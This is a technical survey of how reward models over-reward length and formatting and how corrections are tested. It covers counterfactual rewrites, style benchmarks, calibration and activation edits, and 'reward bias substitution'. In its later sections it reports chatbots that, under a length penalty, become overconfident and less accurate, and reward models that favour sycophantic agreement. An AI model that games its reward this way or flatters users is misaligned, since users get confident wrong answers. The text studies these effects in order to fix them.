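Reber and colleagues' published samples include cases close to both extremes. One answer explains what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" provide. GPT-4o made it negative by writing "unable to", and ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Making it positive again raised the score to 0.109. The original and final scores nearly match, but the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites includes the penalty for reversing the answer's claim. In another sample, a bare list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134. After GPT-4o lengthened and then shortened it, the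 text still contained an explanation missing from the original and scored 0.163. This answer fails the check, but RATE's estimate for it, 0.010, may be close to the effect of length because both rewrites contained much of the added explanation.

Comparing the two directions can also expose the problem. In the invented example, suppose the same rewriter lengthens a short answer, then drops two facts when shortening it again. RATE's estimate is now 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.1. The ATT for length would be 0.6 and the ATU 1.1, though the true effect is 0.1 in both groups. A gap like this suggests a problem but doesn't prove one, since length might really matter more for short answers. If the rewriter had added one fact when lengthening and dropped one when shortening, both estimates would have been 0.6, with no gap between them.

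### A checking procedure

No single comparison is enough, so an analyst should run several:

1. Confirm that the rewrite changed the intended attribute, for example by counting words.
2. List the facts in the two texts whose scores enter the estimate, and mark each fact as shared, missing or new.
3. Compare the original's score with the twice-rewritten version's, pair by pair.
4. Estimate the effect of a placebo attribute, one that the reward model should ignore.
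5. Repeat the experiment with a different rewriter and with several instructions.
6. Have people inspect a random sample of pairs.
7. Report the two directions separately, with the share of pairs that failed each check.

Feldman and colleagues had good reason to carry out step 1, which is easy to skip because a rewriter that follows instructions seems reliable. They varied texts by steering, pushing a language model's internal activations in a direction associated with some feature while it writes. For some features, the measured intensity in the text hardly changed however strongly they steered. They also had a judge model rate each text's coherence from 0 to 3, since strong steering can produce nonsense.

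Counting facts matters most when the intended attribute is length. The analyst should compare the facts in the two rewrites with each other, because RATE never uses the original's score. The analyst can then keep only the pairs with the same facts, though these may come mostly from simple answers with few facts to lose. Another option is to keep every pair and subtract the extra facts' effect on the score, which requires a separate estimate of how much a fact changes the score at constant length. If a language model counts the facts, the analyst should test it by deleting one known fact from each of 50 answers and checking how many deletions it finds.

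A theorem from Feldman and colleagues bounds the error that off-target differences can cause. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference in off-target features between the texts with and without the attribute, after any adjustment, and let $L$ be the most that the outcome can change per unit of that difference. The error in the estimated effect is then at most $2L\delta$. In the example with one restored fact, $L$ is 0.5 per fact and $\delta$ is one fact, so the bound is 1.0, and the actual error is 0.5. The bound accounts only for the listed features, so a bound based on a fact count would miss the effect of a change in tone.

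The placebo in step 4 should need about as much rewriting as the real attribute. Reber and colleagues' placebo, whether a review starts with a vowel, is a poor one for length because a rewriter is unlikely to drop facts when it only has to change the first word. Asking for new wording at the same length would test for more kinds of tidying, but it still couldn't replace the fact count.

Step 5 shows how much the estimated effect depends on the rewriter. If two rewriters given the same instruction produce length effects of 0.1 and 0.6, they are applying different treatments, and averaging the two estimates would hide this.

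The people who do the final inspection should not know which attribute the analyst meant to change, and they should be asked what information appears in only one of the two texts. Preferences, which Bharadwaj and colleagues collected for a different purpose, don't show whether the rewriter dropped a fact. If inspectors find no lost facts in 100 random pairs, the true rate is probably below 3%. If each lost fact changes the score by 0.5 points and no pair loses more than one, a rate below 3% would limit the average error to about 0.015 points.

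Reber and colleagues acknowledge that rewrite quality has no ground truth and that judging it is subjective, but they found it fairly easy to judge by reading the results. Readers will probably notice blunders such as "frustratingly square" clothes, but they can easily overlook a missing detail in a fluent answer.

### Benchmarks that vary style

Ready-made sets of style variants save the analyst the rewriting, but they need the same checks. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested in *RM-Bench* whether reward models can recognise a wrong answer when its style is more appealing. For each of 1,327 prompts, they took a correct response and an incorrect one, in most cases both from GPT-4o. They then used GPT-4o to produce three versions of each response, one concise, one detailed in plain text and one detailed in Markdown.

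Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is easy when the correct response has the more elaborate style, normal when the styles match, and hard when the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. The reward model with the best overall score at the time, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones, the last of which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

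*AdaJudge* (2026), which describes the benchmark in an appendix, calls it an explicit test of robustness to stylistic bias. The average lengths of the correct responses, in tokens, suggest that it tests more than style:

| Domain | Concise | Detailed, plain text | Detailed, Markdown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 385 |
| Maths | 319 | 500 | 720 |
| Code | 503 | 628 | 664 |

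The concise versions are summaries, and a 40-token summary can't hold everything in a 351-token response. The plain-text versions should preserve the content better, since Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to remove the Markdown "without altering the content". This shortened the code responses by only 5% but the safety responses by 55%, far more than removing asterisks and # signs is likely to account for. GPT-4o probably cut text from the safety responses as well, so the code responses provide the cleanest test of formatting.

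Hard accuracy is still informative, because a reward model that gave enough weight to correctness would reject the elaborate but wrong response. But a long response with one error may also contain several correct facts that the summary leaves out, so a model that prefers it isn't necessarily rewarding style. Liu and colleagues' example about Schrödinger's cat is more convincing. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered one reward model's score only from 4.48 to 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raised it to 4.66. The clause contains almost no information, so this looks like a reward for padding, though it is only one example, and the researchers chose it.

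A high hard score doesn't prove that a model ignores style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, so it apparently favored the plainer response. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted a reward model's training examples and raised its hard accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6%. Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and normal accuracy from 70.6% to 69.1%. The new model relied less on style but was no better at spotting errors when the styles matched, which the hard score alone would not have shown.

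Changing one formatting feature at a time avoids some of these problems. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) took responses that contained a given pattern and removed it, making 200 pairs for each pattern. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, with links 87.25% and with lists 75.75%. Removing bold type leaves every word in place, but removing a link takes away a source that the reader could have checked, so the preference for links may be partly a preference for content. Because all the pairs started from responses that had the pattern, the results also don't show the effect of adding bold type to responses written without it.

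Zhang and colleagues conclude that human evaluators have strong format biases too, but their evidence about people is much weaker. In about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, 7.6% of the preferred responses contained bold type, compared with 4.5% of the others. The two groups of responses also differed in content, so this is the same kind of association that style control starts from.

### Experiments with human readers

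The experiments on signalling in textbooks come closest to changing only the presentation for human readers, but they measured learning, not votes. Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues tested longer explanations and measured confidence and accuracy. Neither set of experiments measured how often arena users would choose the formatted or longer version of the same answer.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) measured preferences between two versions of a text. Miletić and Falk took passages from research papers on language technology, mostly from the introductions, and had GPT-3.5 improve them. Twenty researchers in the field each compared 20 pairs, so two people rated each of the 200 pairs. The raters indicated which version better fitted statements such as "I read this text smoothly and fluently". The table gives the average preference for GPT-3.5's version,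 on a scale from −2 to 2, and the same preference in standard deviations of the ratings.

| Quality | Average preference | Effect size |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Excitement | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The readers found GPT-3.5's versions clearer and more exciting. Their preference on authenticity was small, and their preference on trustworthiness wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.054). The test statistics imply that the analysis treated about 400 ratings as independent, although they came from 20 people. The clarity result would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but the authenticity result (p = 0.019) might not.

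In Miletić and Falk's study, GPT-3.5 often removed references when it rewrote passages, which is a problem for using the study as evidence about style. A passage without references may be easier to read but less useful to a researcher, so its higher clarity rating isn't purely an effect of wording. Miletić and Falk also drew at random from ten rewriting instructions, including a simple request to improve the text and a request to refine its "grammar, tone, and readability". This mixture is realistic, because the instructions came from colleagues and students, and it suits a study of what AI editing does to papers, but it doesn't identify which change the readers liked.

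Readers' beliefs about which version came from a language model may also have affected their preferences. Most of the five readers interviewed said they had tried to guess, and they generally viewed such writing negatively. Miletić and Falk had excluded pairs with obvious signs of AI or formatting, so the study can't show whether people prefer text with headings or bold type.

### A design for an arena

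An arena could run a better experiment on live prompts, so that people would still be judging answers to their own questions. After both models answered, a rewriter would prepare three versions of each answer: one reworded at the same length, one padded, and one as long as the padded version but with extra facts. The site would then pick one version of each answer at random, regardless of which model wrote it. Voters would see only rewritten answers, because if originals were included, only some of the answers would have been tidied by the rewriter.

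The site should check all six texts before the draw and, if any of them fails, run an ordinary battle outside the experiment. If it checked a padded version only after drawing it, and discarded the battle when that version had lost a fact, the padded group would end up with the answers that were easiest to pad. Random assignment can't correct a bad rewrite because, as Feldman and colleagues point out, it makes the readers of different texts comparable, but the texts can still differ in ways that the researcher didn't intend.

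Waiting time also matters, since Showdown's users tended to prefer slower answers. The site would have to hold both answers until every version was ready and then show them together, which would make it slower to use. Users should vote right after the first exchange, because if the conversation continued, the model would be replying to a discussion of text it hadn't written.

In some battles, the site could show two versions of the same answer. With no difference between models to add noise, about 780 decisive votes would give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55 to 45. But voters might notice that the answers were nearly identical and look for the difference, which they don't normally do. Battles between different models are more realistic but need many more votes. It would make sense to run both kinds, and to compare the padded version with the reworded one to estimate the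 effect of length without new content.

### Could a regression have predicted the result?

Arenas already have millions of ordinary votes, so it would be convenient if a regression on those votes gave the same answer as an experiment. The two nearly agreed in one simpler setting. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two numbers, or which of two baby names, they preferred. They used 200 numbers below 1,000 and 200 common American first names, worded the question 50 ways, and presented each pair in both orders. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature, such as a number being prime or a name being popular in 2020, contributed to winning.

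The researchers tested these estimates with minimal pairs, which differ in one feature and are otherwise as similar as possible. The regression's predictions correlated with the experimental win rates at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names, with average errors of 5.1 and 7.8 percentage points.

A simple count of wins hid the models' strong preference for multiples of 10, but the regression recovered it by including correlated features. In the ordinary comparisons, multiples of 10 won only 37% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, which looks like indifference or mild dislike. In minimal pairs, they won 81% to 85% of the time. The results probably differed because multiples of 10 are never prime and tend to have smaller digit sums, while the models generally favored primes and larger digit sums.

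This is encouraging for style control, but chatbot answers are harder to analyze than numbers. A program can calculate everything relevant about a number from its digits, but it cannot reliably determine whether an answer is correct, complete or suited to the person who asked, so an arena regression leaves out some of the strongest causes of votes. It is also harder to find two explanations that differ mainly in one feature than two numbers that do. Blumer and colleagues chose short items because the words in a longer text interact, which makes it hard to tell what decided a preference.

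The voters were also language models, and their preferences depended on how the researchers phrased the question. When asked which of two names they would "put first", the models overwhelmingly picked the one that came first alphabetically. Anyone using a judge model to compare rewrites should therefore vary the wording of both the question and the rewrite instruction.

An average error of five points matters little for a preference as strong as the one for multiples of 10, but the same error might be too large for studying style. In the French votes, with all the controls in place, one standard deviation more bold type raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 53%, an estimated effect smaller than that error.

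## Correcting a reward model for style, and how corrections fail

A developer who finds that a reward model rewards length too heavily can adjust its scores, retrain it on better examples or edit its internal calculations. Each method requires deciding what the corrected scores should look like, and researchers have made different choices.

### What a corrected reward should ignore

Some researchers want rewards to have no relationship with length across a whole dataset. Others want a reward that doesn't change when a response gets longer but its content, or at least its correctness, stays the same. A reward model can meet one of these goals perfectly and fail the other.

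Suppose half of the responses in a dataset are complete and 300 words long, while the rest leave out a step and are 100 words long. A reward model that scores only completeness gives the complete responses 2 points and the others 1. Padding a response wouldn't change its score, so the model has no length bias at fixed content, yet its scores correlate perfectly with length. Removing that correlation would remove the one-point advantage of complete responses. This is over-adjustment, and more careful statistics can't prevent it when the goal is zero correlation.

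*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) aims for zero correlation between length and reward, but concedes that the right correlation may not be zero, because people often favor detailed responses, which tend to be longer. Users also sometimes ask for a particular length. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, therefore want a reward model to separate what a response says from whether it has the requested length. A reward model that ignored length couldn't judge whether a response met such a request.

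The fixed-content goal is easier to defend but harder to test, since testing it requires responses that differ only in length. *One Bias After Another* uses a weaker version suited to mathematics, in which extra words alone must never make a reward model score a wrong answer above a right one. Under this rule, a reward model can still give a fuller explanation a higher score.

### Subtracting the fitted length term

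The cheapest correction leaves the reward model alone and changes its scores afterwards. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x)=r^*(x)+b(c(x)),$$

where $x$ is a prompt with its response and $c(x)$ is the response's length in characters. They estimate the average reward at each length, $\hat r(c)$, with a local regression that gives most weight to responses of similar length. The corrected gap between two responses is

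$$r(x_1)-r(x_2)-\big[\hat r(c_1)-\hat r(c_2)\big].$$

For example, suppose responses of 1,800 characters average 1.2 points and responses of 600 characters average 0.7. In any pair with these lengths, the method subtracts the 0.5-point difference from the longer response's lead. A longer response that led by 0.7 still wins by 0.2, but one that led by 0.2 now loses by 0.3.

Whether that reversal is right depends on where the 0.5 came from. The average reward at a given length is $E[r^*\mid c]+b(c)$, so it includes any real difference in quality between long and short responses. Huang and colleagues' method requires the average true gap to be zero for every pair of lengths, which means that 1,800-character responses are on average no better than 600-character ones. If 0.4 of the 0.5 points reflected useful content, the correct deduction would have been 0.1 and the long response should have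 kept its narrow lead.

Across 33 reward models on the RewardBench benchmark, the local regression lowered the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character lowered it only to 0.21, partly because the same penalty is large for one reward model and trivial for another. The penalty also left some reward models favoring short responses. Applying the penalty and then the local regression raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points. Correcting for the number of Markdown elements raised it by 1.9 points.

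Huang and colleagues also used the corrected rewards to pick training examples for two chatbots. Compared with using the uncorrected rewards, this raised length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 for Gemma 2 9B. These gains are weaker evidence than they seem, because the length-controlled win rate also discounts everything that comes with length, even when it is useful. The training lowered the chatbots' scores on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, but it lowered them less with the corrected rewards, which is more persuasive evidence.

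*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* applies the same idea during training. It uses a small extra model to learn the curve that relates length to reward, then builds that curve into the reward model's training.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

Retraining can directly target the effect of style with content held fixed if the training data include suitable pairs. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) use GPT-4o-mini to make two kinds of pairs: those with the same content but different lengths, and those with about the same length but better or worse content.

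Suppose answer A to the radiator question gives the basic steps in 80 words, and answer B gives the same steps and the warning about boiler pressure in 45. A reward model scores A at 1.4 and B at 1.1. GPT-4o-mini then compresses A to 45 words without changing its meaning, and the compressed version, A′, scores 0.8. A scored higher than B, but A′ scores lower, so the original ranking apparently depended on length. Kim and colleagues add the original pair to the training data with B as the winner. They also add a pair in which A beats A″, an 80-word version with a step missing, to train the reward model to distinguish answers by content when their lengths are the same.

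The reasoning depends on A′ containing everything in A. If the compression dropped a step, B should beat A′ but may not be better than A. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to reject rewrites that had changed the wrong thing, and it rejected fewer than 1% of about 945,000 rewrites. Either GPT-4o-mini is very reliable or the classifier is lenient. The labels are another weakness. B wins because a reference reward model switched to it, and no person checked the choice, so any other bias in that reward model can pass into the new training data.

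By this test, 47% of the 49,861 pairs they examined showed length bias. This share is weak evidence about preference data in general, because they had selected pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer. They then retrained a three-billion-parameter reward model on 412,286 pairs.

| Accuracy | Original | Retrained |
|---|---:|---:|
| RewardBench, average | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
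| Arena pairs in which people chose a much shorter response | 24.9% | 49.3% |

The retrained model scores about 50% in every row, the same as random guessing. Guessing would therefore also produce the apparent success in the last row, where the original reward model picked the longer response in about three-quarters of the pairs. On the harder RewardBench 2, factuality rose from 36.4% to 46.1%, while maths fell from 35.0% to 24.4% and precise instruction following from 27.5% to 19.7%. The paper lists an increase in the average from 25.0% to 27.6%, but the original model's five category scores average 29.3%.

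The chatbot trained on the new rewards did better than one would expect from these figures. Against Llama 2 7B, it won 32.6% of comparisons, compared with 28.5% for a chatbot trained on the old rewards, even though its responses were little more than half as long. Random rewards would be unlikely to produce that result, so the retrained reward model must have learned something useful about the training prompts, even if it can't rank the benchmark's pairs.

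#### Comparing prompts instead of responses

The method that Cai and colleagues propose keeps the response fixed and changes the prompt. They call it a response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model. For a preferred response $y_w$ to prompt $x$, they write a second prompt, $x_1$, which adds a length limit that $y_w$ breaks. For the rejected response $y_l$, they write $x_2$, which adds a limit that $y_l$ meets. The reward model then learns from two new comparisons alongside the ordinary one:

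$$P(x\succ x_1\mid y_w)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x_1,y_w)\big),$$

$$P(x_2\succ x\mid y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x_2,y_l)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose $y_w$ has 120 words and $y_l$ has 60. Adding "in 80 words or less" to the question should lower the score of $y_w$ and raise the score of $y_l$. Each comparison has the same response on both sides, so a general preference for long responses can't help the reward model order the scores correctly. It has to compare the response's length with the limit.

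The reward model needs both comparisons to learn this. With only the first, it could fit the training data by lowering the score whenever a prompt mentions a length limit, regardless of the response. When Cai and colleagues left out the second comparison, the model did score responses lower if the prompt set a limit, even when the response obeyed it. Its accuracy on length instructions fell to between 33% and 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

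When they replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt", six ordinary reward models still agreed with the human preferences 58% to 65% of the time, about as often as with the real prompts. Always choosing the longer response would have agreed with them 60% of the time.

To measure quality without this shortcut, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each pair twice, once with the better response longer and once with it shorter. Ordinary reward models were right in 54% to 61% of these comparisons, and the response-conditioned ones in 70% to 73%. ODIN, an earlier method that gives a reward model separate outputs for length and quality, reached 56% to 68%. Cai and colleagues also report that the response-conditioned models followed length instructions better. Training directly on those instructions had also improved this, but it reduced accuracy on content.

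This seems the most promising retraining method because it teaches the reward model when length matters, rather than that it never does. But the evidence comes from models of at most eight billion parameters, and the second comparison assumes that a response deserves a higher score if its prompt contained a length limit that it happened to meet, which isn't obviously true.

### Removing a direction from the activations

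A reward model turns a text into a long list of numbers, its internal activations, and in most designs a final linear layer turns these into a score. If a direction in the activations tracks the text's length, a developer can remove that direction without retraining.

*One Bias After Another* finds such a direction by averaging. Let $\bar h_{\text{verbose}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{concise}}$ be the average activations for verbose and concise versions of correct answers. The direction $p$ is their difference, scaled to length one, and the correction removes each text's component along it:

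$$p=\frac{\bar h_{\text{verbose}}-\bar h_{\text{concise}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{verbose}}-\bar h_{\text{concise}}\rVert},\qquad h_{\text{new}}=h-(p^\top h)\,p.$$

If the score is $w^\top h$ plus a constant, removing the component of $h$ along $p$ lowers the score by $(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$. Suppose $w^\top p$ is 0.5. A concise answer scores 2.5 and has a component of 1 along $p$, while a verbose answer scores 4.5 and has a component of 5. The correction subtracts 0.5 from the first score and 2.5 from the second, so both become 2.0.

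The average activations of the two groups differ only along $p$, so removing $p$ makes their average scores exactly equal, whatever caused the gap. If the verbose versions had also been clearer, the correction would have removed the credit for clarity too. The method therefore needs pairs that differ, on average, only in verbosity.

#### Right answers that lose for being long

The researchers built their pairs from grade-school maths problems in GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, which gave them a correct answer (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words). Llama then wrote a verbose version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is concise or verbose.

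The table shows how often five reward models chose the correct answer, before and after the correction. The first is an older model, and the other four are recent.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
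| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones when their lengths are similar, but it appears excellent when the right answer is also the longer one. The recent models instead penalize length. Their developers selected training data to discourage a preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected. Making the right answer verbose lowered the success rate of AllenAI's model by 25 points, so in at least a quarter of the problems, a concise wrong answer outscored the right one only after the right one was made verbose. Some of the penalty may be fair, since Llama could have introduced errors while expanding the answers, but this probably doesn't explain all of it.

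The correction closed most of the gap for three of the recent models without making them worse at concise answers. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. DeBERTa has the best result in the table if judged only by the gap, but its gap closed only because its accuracy on verbose answers fell to chance.

Whether the correction succeeded on RewardBench 2 depends on its goal. It raised the correlation between length and reward for AllenAI's model from 0.37 to 0.44. That is a failure if the goal is zero correlation, but it is what one would expect from removing an unfair penalty on long, correct answers. The five models' average accuracy on this benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers call the corrected models no worse than the originals, but they allowed a margin of five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

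The researchers had less success using the same method on sycophancy, here meaning a preference for responses that agree with an answer the user has suggested. For AllenAI's model on GSM8K, the method increased agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%. On problems the model had got wrong by itself, it cut agreement with right suggestions from 96.3% to 27.6%. Agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong probably produce similar activations, so a single direction can't separate them.

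### When the pressure moves to another feature

Even a correction that removes exactly what it should can have bad results once a chatbot trains on the new rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open chatbot, with the reward

$$R_{\text{new}}=R-\lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100},$$

where $R$ came from Skywork-Llama-8B. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting four times from different random seeds, for 600 steps on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The training method, GRPO, generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average.

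| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the chatbot stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, free-form questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the chatbot became more confident, less accurate and worse at signalling when it might be wrong. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which penalising one way of getting a high reward leads the model to learn another during training.

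Confidence is a plausible alternative because deleting a hedge shortens the answer, and reward models already score hedged answers lower. In *One Bias After Another*, starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered the reward models' accuracy by about 23 points on average.

Confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused both changes. It is less clear whether the shift towards confidence caused the loss of accuracy. A shorter response leaves less room to work towards an answer, which could lower accuracy even if the tone stayed the same. The experiment used only one small chatbot and one reward model.

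Length may be tied to flattery in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other users judged them to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, though it didn't do so measurably in the training runs. When the researchers asked the models for a simple verdict instead, length had no reliable association with the verdict.

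#### Sorting the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a chatbot trained on the original rewards with one trained on the corrected rewards. They ask whether true quality changed and whether any spurious feature changed besides the targeted one. A feature is spurious here if it makes no difference to quality once the prompt and the other measured features are fixed.

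| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Correction with no effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length-penalty run belongs in the bottom right-hand cell if factual accuracy is the measure of quality. A contaminated success is easy to miss because overall quality improves while a new problem develops. The same correction can also fall in different cells depending on which texts the developer used to estimate it, and the researchers treat that sensitivity as a separate failure.

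#### Why a fixed test set can't tell them apart

Developers usually judge a corrected reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses, such as RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can distinguish success from contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of every response in the set. Their proof constructs four starting chatbots for which all the test results are identical but the same correction leads to four different outcomes.

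A small example shows why. When training keeps a chatbot close to its starting behaviour, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ and $\beta$ determines how closely the chatbot stays to its start. Suppose there are three possible responses to a prompt:

| Response | True quality | Original reward | Corrected reward |
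|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Padded and correct | 0.6 | 2 | 1 |
| Short and correct | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Short, confident and wrong | 0.0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose $\beta=1$ and a chatbot starts out giving the padded response half the time and the short correct one the other half. The original rewards raise the padded share to 73%, for an average quality of 0.71. The corrected rewards leave it at 50%, for an average quality of 0.80. If the chatbot's short responses are instead always the confident wrong ones, the correction also lowers the padded share from 73% to 50%, but confident errors rise from 27% to 50% and average quality falls from 0.44 to 0.30.

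The rewards are the same for both chatbots, so any fixed test set gives the same results for both. The chatbots differ in what they tend to write when they stop padding, and the test set contains no information about that.

The scale of the rewards matters too. Doubling all of them leaves every ranking unchanged but has the same effect as halving $\beta$. In the example, doubling the original rewards would raise the padded response from 73% to 88%. Corrections often change this scale, and a benchmark that only counts correct rankings won't show the change.

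#### Published corrections under a harder test

Lamparth and colleagues retested Huang and colleagues' calibration and the activation correction on five reward models. They used best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes several responses and the reward model picks one.

On AlpacaEval, the calibration reduced the average correlation between length and reward across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt, and among those responses the four recent reward models now favored shorter ones. For three of the models, this correlation with length was stronger than their original one. On GSM8K, by contrast, all four favored longer responses more than before.

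A length correction that averages over prompts can create a bias against longer responses, even when the averages are exact. Suppose a reward model gives every response to an easy question a score of 1, at 100, 200 or 300 words, and every response to a hard question a score of 3, at 200, 300 or 400 words. Length doesn't affect the score within either question. Across both questions, however, the average score is 1 at 100 words, 2 at 200 and 300, and 3 at 400. Subtracting these averages removes the overall correlation between length and score, but the 100-word response to the easy question now scores one point higher than the 200-word one, and the 300-word response to the hard question scores one point higher than the 400-word one.

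The effects on quality were mixed. The calibration improved length-controlled win rates for two reward models and lowered them for two others, and for one it reduced accuracy on GSM8K by 3.6 points. The activation correction did better, improving the win rate for four of the five models, though the AlpacaEval test needed a new direction estimated from AlpacaEval prompts. When used to choose from 64 responses on GSM8K, it raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

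Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, counting results from the group's own retest. Twelve others measured the trained chatbot and found an improvement, but didn't report enough about other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in the trained chatbot's quality. None of the 30 provided the evidence needed to confirm a clean success, though many of the corrections may work well.

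### Testing the trained chatbot

The obvious remedy is to test the responses the chatbot writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is enough to tell the outcomes apart, provided one compares chatbots trained with and without the correction and measures both quality and the other spurious features. In the three-response example, reading a sample from each chatbot would reveal the extra confident errors. Best-of-N selection is an approximation that takes less compute, but it can only choose among responses the chatbot already writes.

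The proof assumes a measure of true quality, which preference scores were supposed to provide. A program can check answers to trivia and arithmetic, but advice and explanations are usually graded by a judge model, which may share the bias being corrected. Controlling the judge's verdicts for length again requires deciding how much credit length deserves.

Someone also has to list the spurious features in advance. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, but training can always shift to a feature outside the list. Preference data alone can't determine which features belong on the list. Length, for example, is partly informative because longer responses tend to contain more, as Hu and colleagues argue. A developer who lists it as purely spurious will mistake lost content for a successful correction.

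Averages can also hide changes. If a chatbot starts hedging on easy questions and stops hedging on hard ones, its average confidence may stay the same while its usefulness declines.

### Judging a claimed correction

Someone deciding whether to trust a corrected reward model can work through these checks, roughly in order of cost:

1. Find out what the correction holds fixed. If the only aim was zero correlation with length, assume that it has removed some credit for content until other evidence shows otherwise.
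2. Read a sample of the pairs behind it, and ask whether a person or another reward model chose the winners.
3. Compare long correct responses with short wrong ones, then short correct responses with long wrong ones. Accuracy should be similar in the two tests and well above chance in both.
4. Calculate the correlation with length separately for each prompt.
5. Score one response under a word limit that it meets and another that it breaks. Breaking the limit should cost points.
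6. Compare the spread of the rewards before and after the correction. If it has changed, adjust $\beta$ before comparing trained chatbots.
7. Train or select with the original and the corrected rewards, using at least two starting chatbots from different families.
8. In the resulting responses, measure confidence, sycophancy and formatting as well as length, broken down by type of question.
9. Judge quality by something that doesn't share the bias, such as checkable answers or how well people complete a task with the response.
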